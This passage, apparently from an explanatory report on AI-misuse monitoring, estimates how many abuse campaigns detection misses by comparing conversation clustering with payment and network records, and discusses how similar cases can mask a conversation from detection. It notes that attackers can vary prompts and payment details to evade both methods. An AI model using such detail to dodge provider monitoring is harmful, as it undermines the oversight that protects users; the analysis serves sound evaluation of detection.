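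None of these reports gives a miss rate for campaigns. A company could estimate one by comparing two detection methods. Suppose it finds 40 campaigns by clustering conversations and 30 from payment and network records, with 20 on both lists. Clustering found two thirds of the campaigns on the second list. If the methods work independently, clustering also found about two thirds of all campaigns, so the total is about 60. The company has found 50 of them and missed about ten. In practice the estimate would probably be too low, because a careful attacker can vary both prompts and payment details to evade both methods.

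Even a miss rate would not show whether masking caused the misses. Readers would also need to know the detection score, the neighbourhood size or number of clusters, how many similar cases were present at the time, and whether the baseline included them. Companies have reasons to keep such details secret, as Anthropic does with the number of clusters in Clio.

A company could test for masking privately by scoring one conversation from a confirmed campaign twice, with and without the rest of the campaign in the data.
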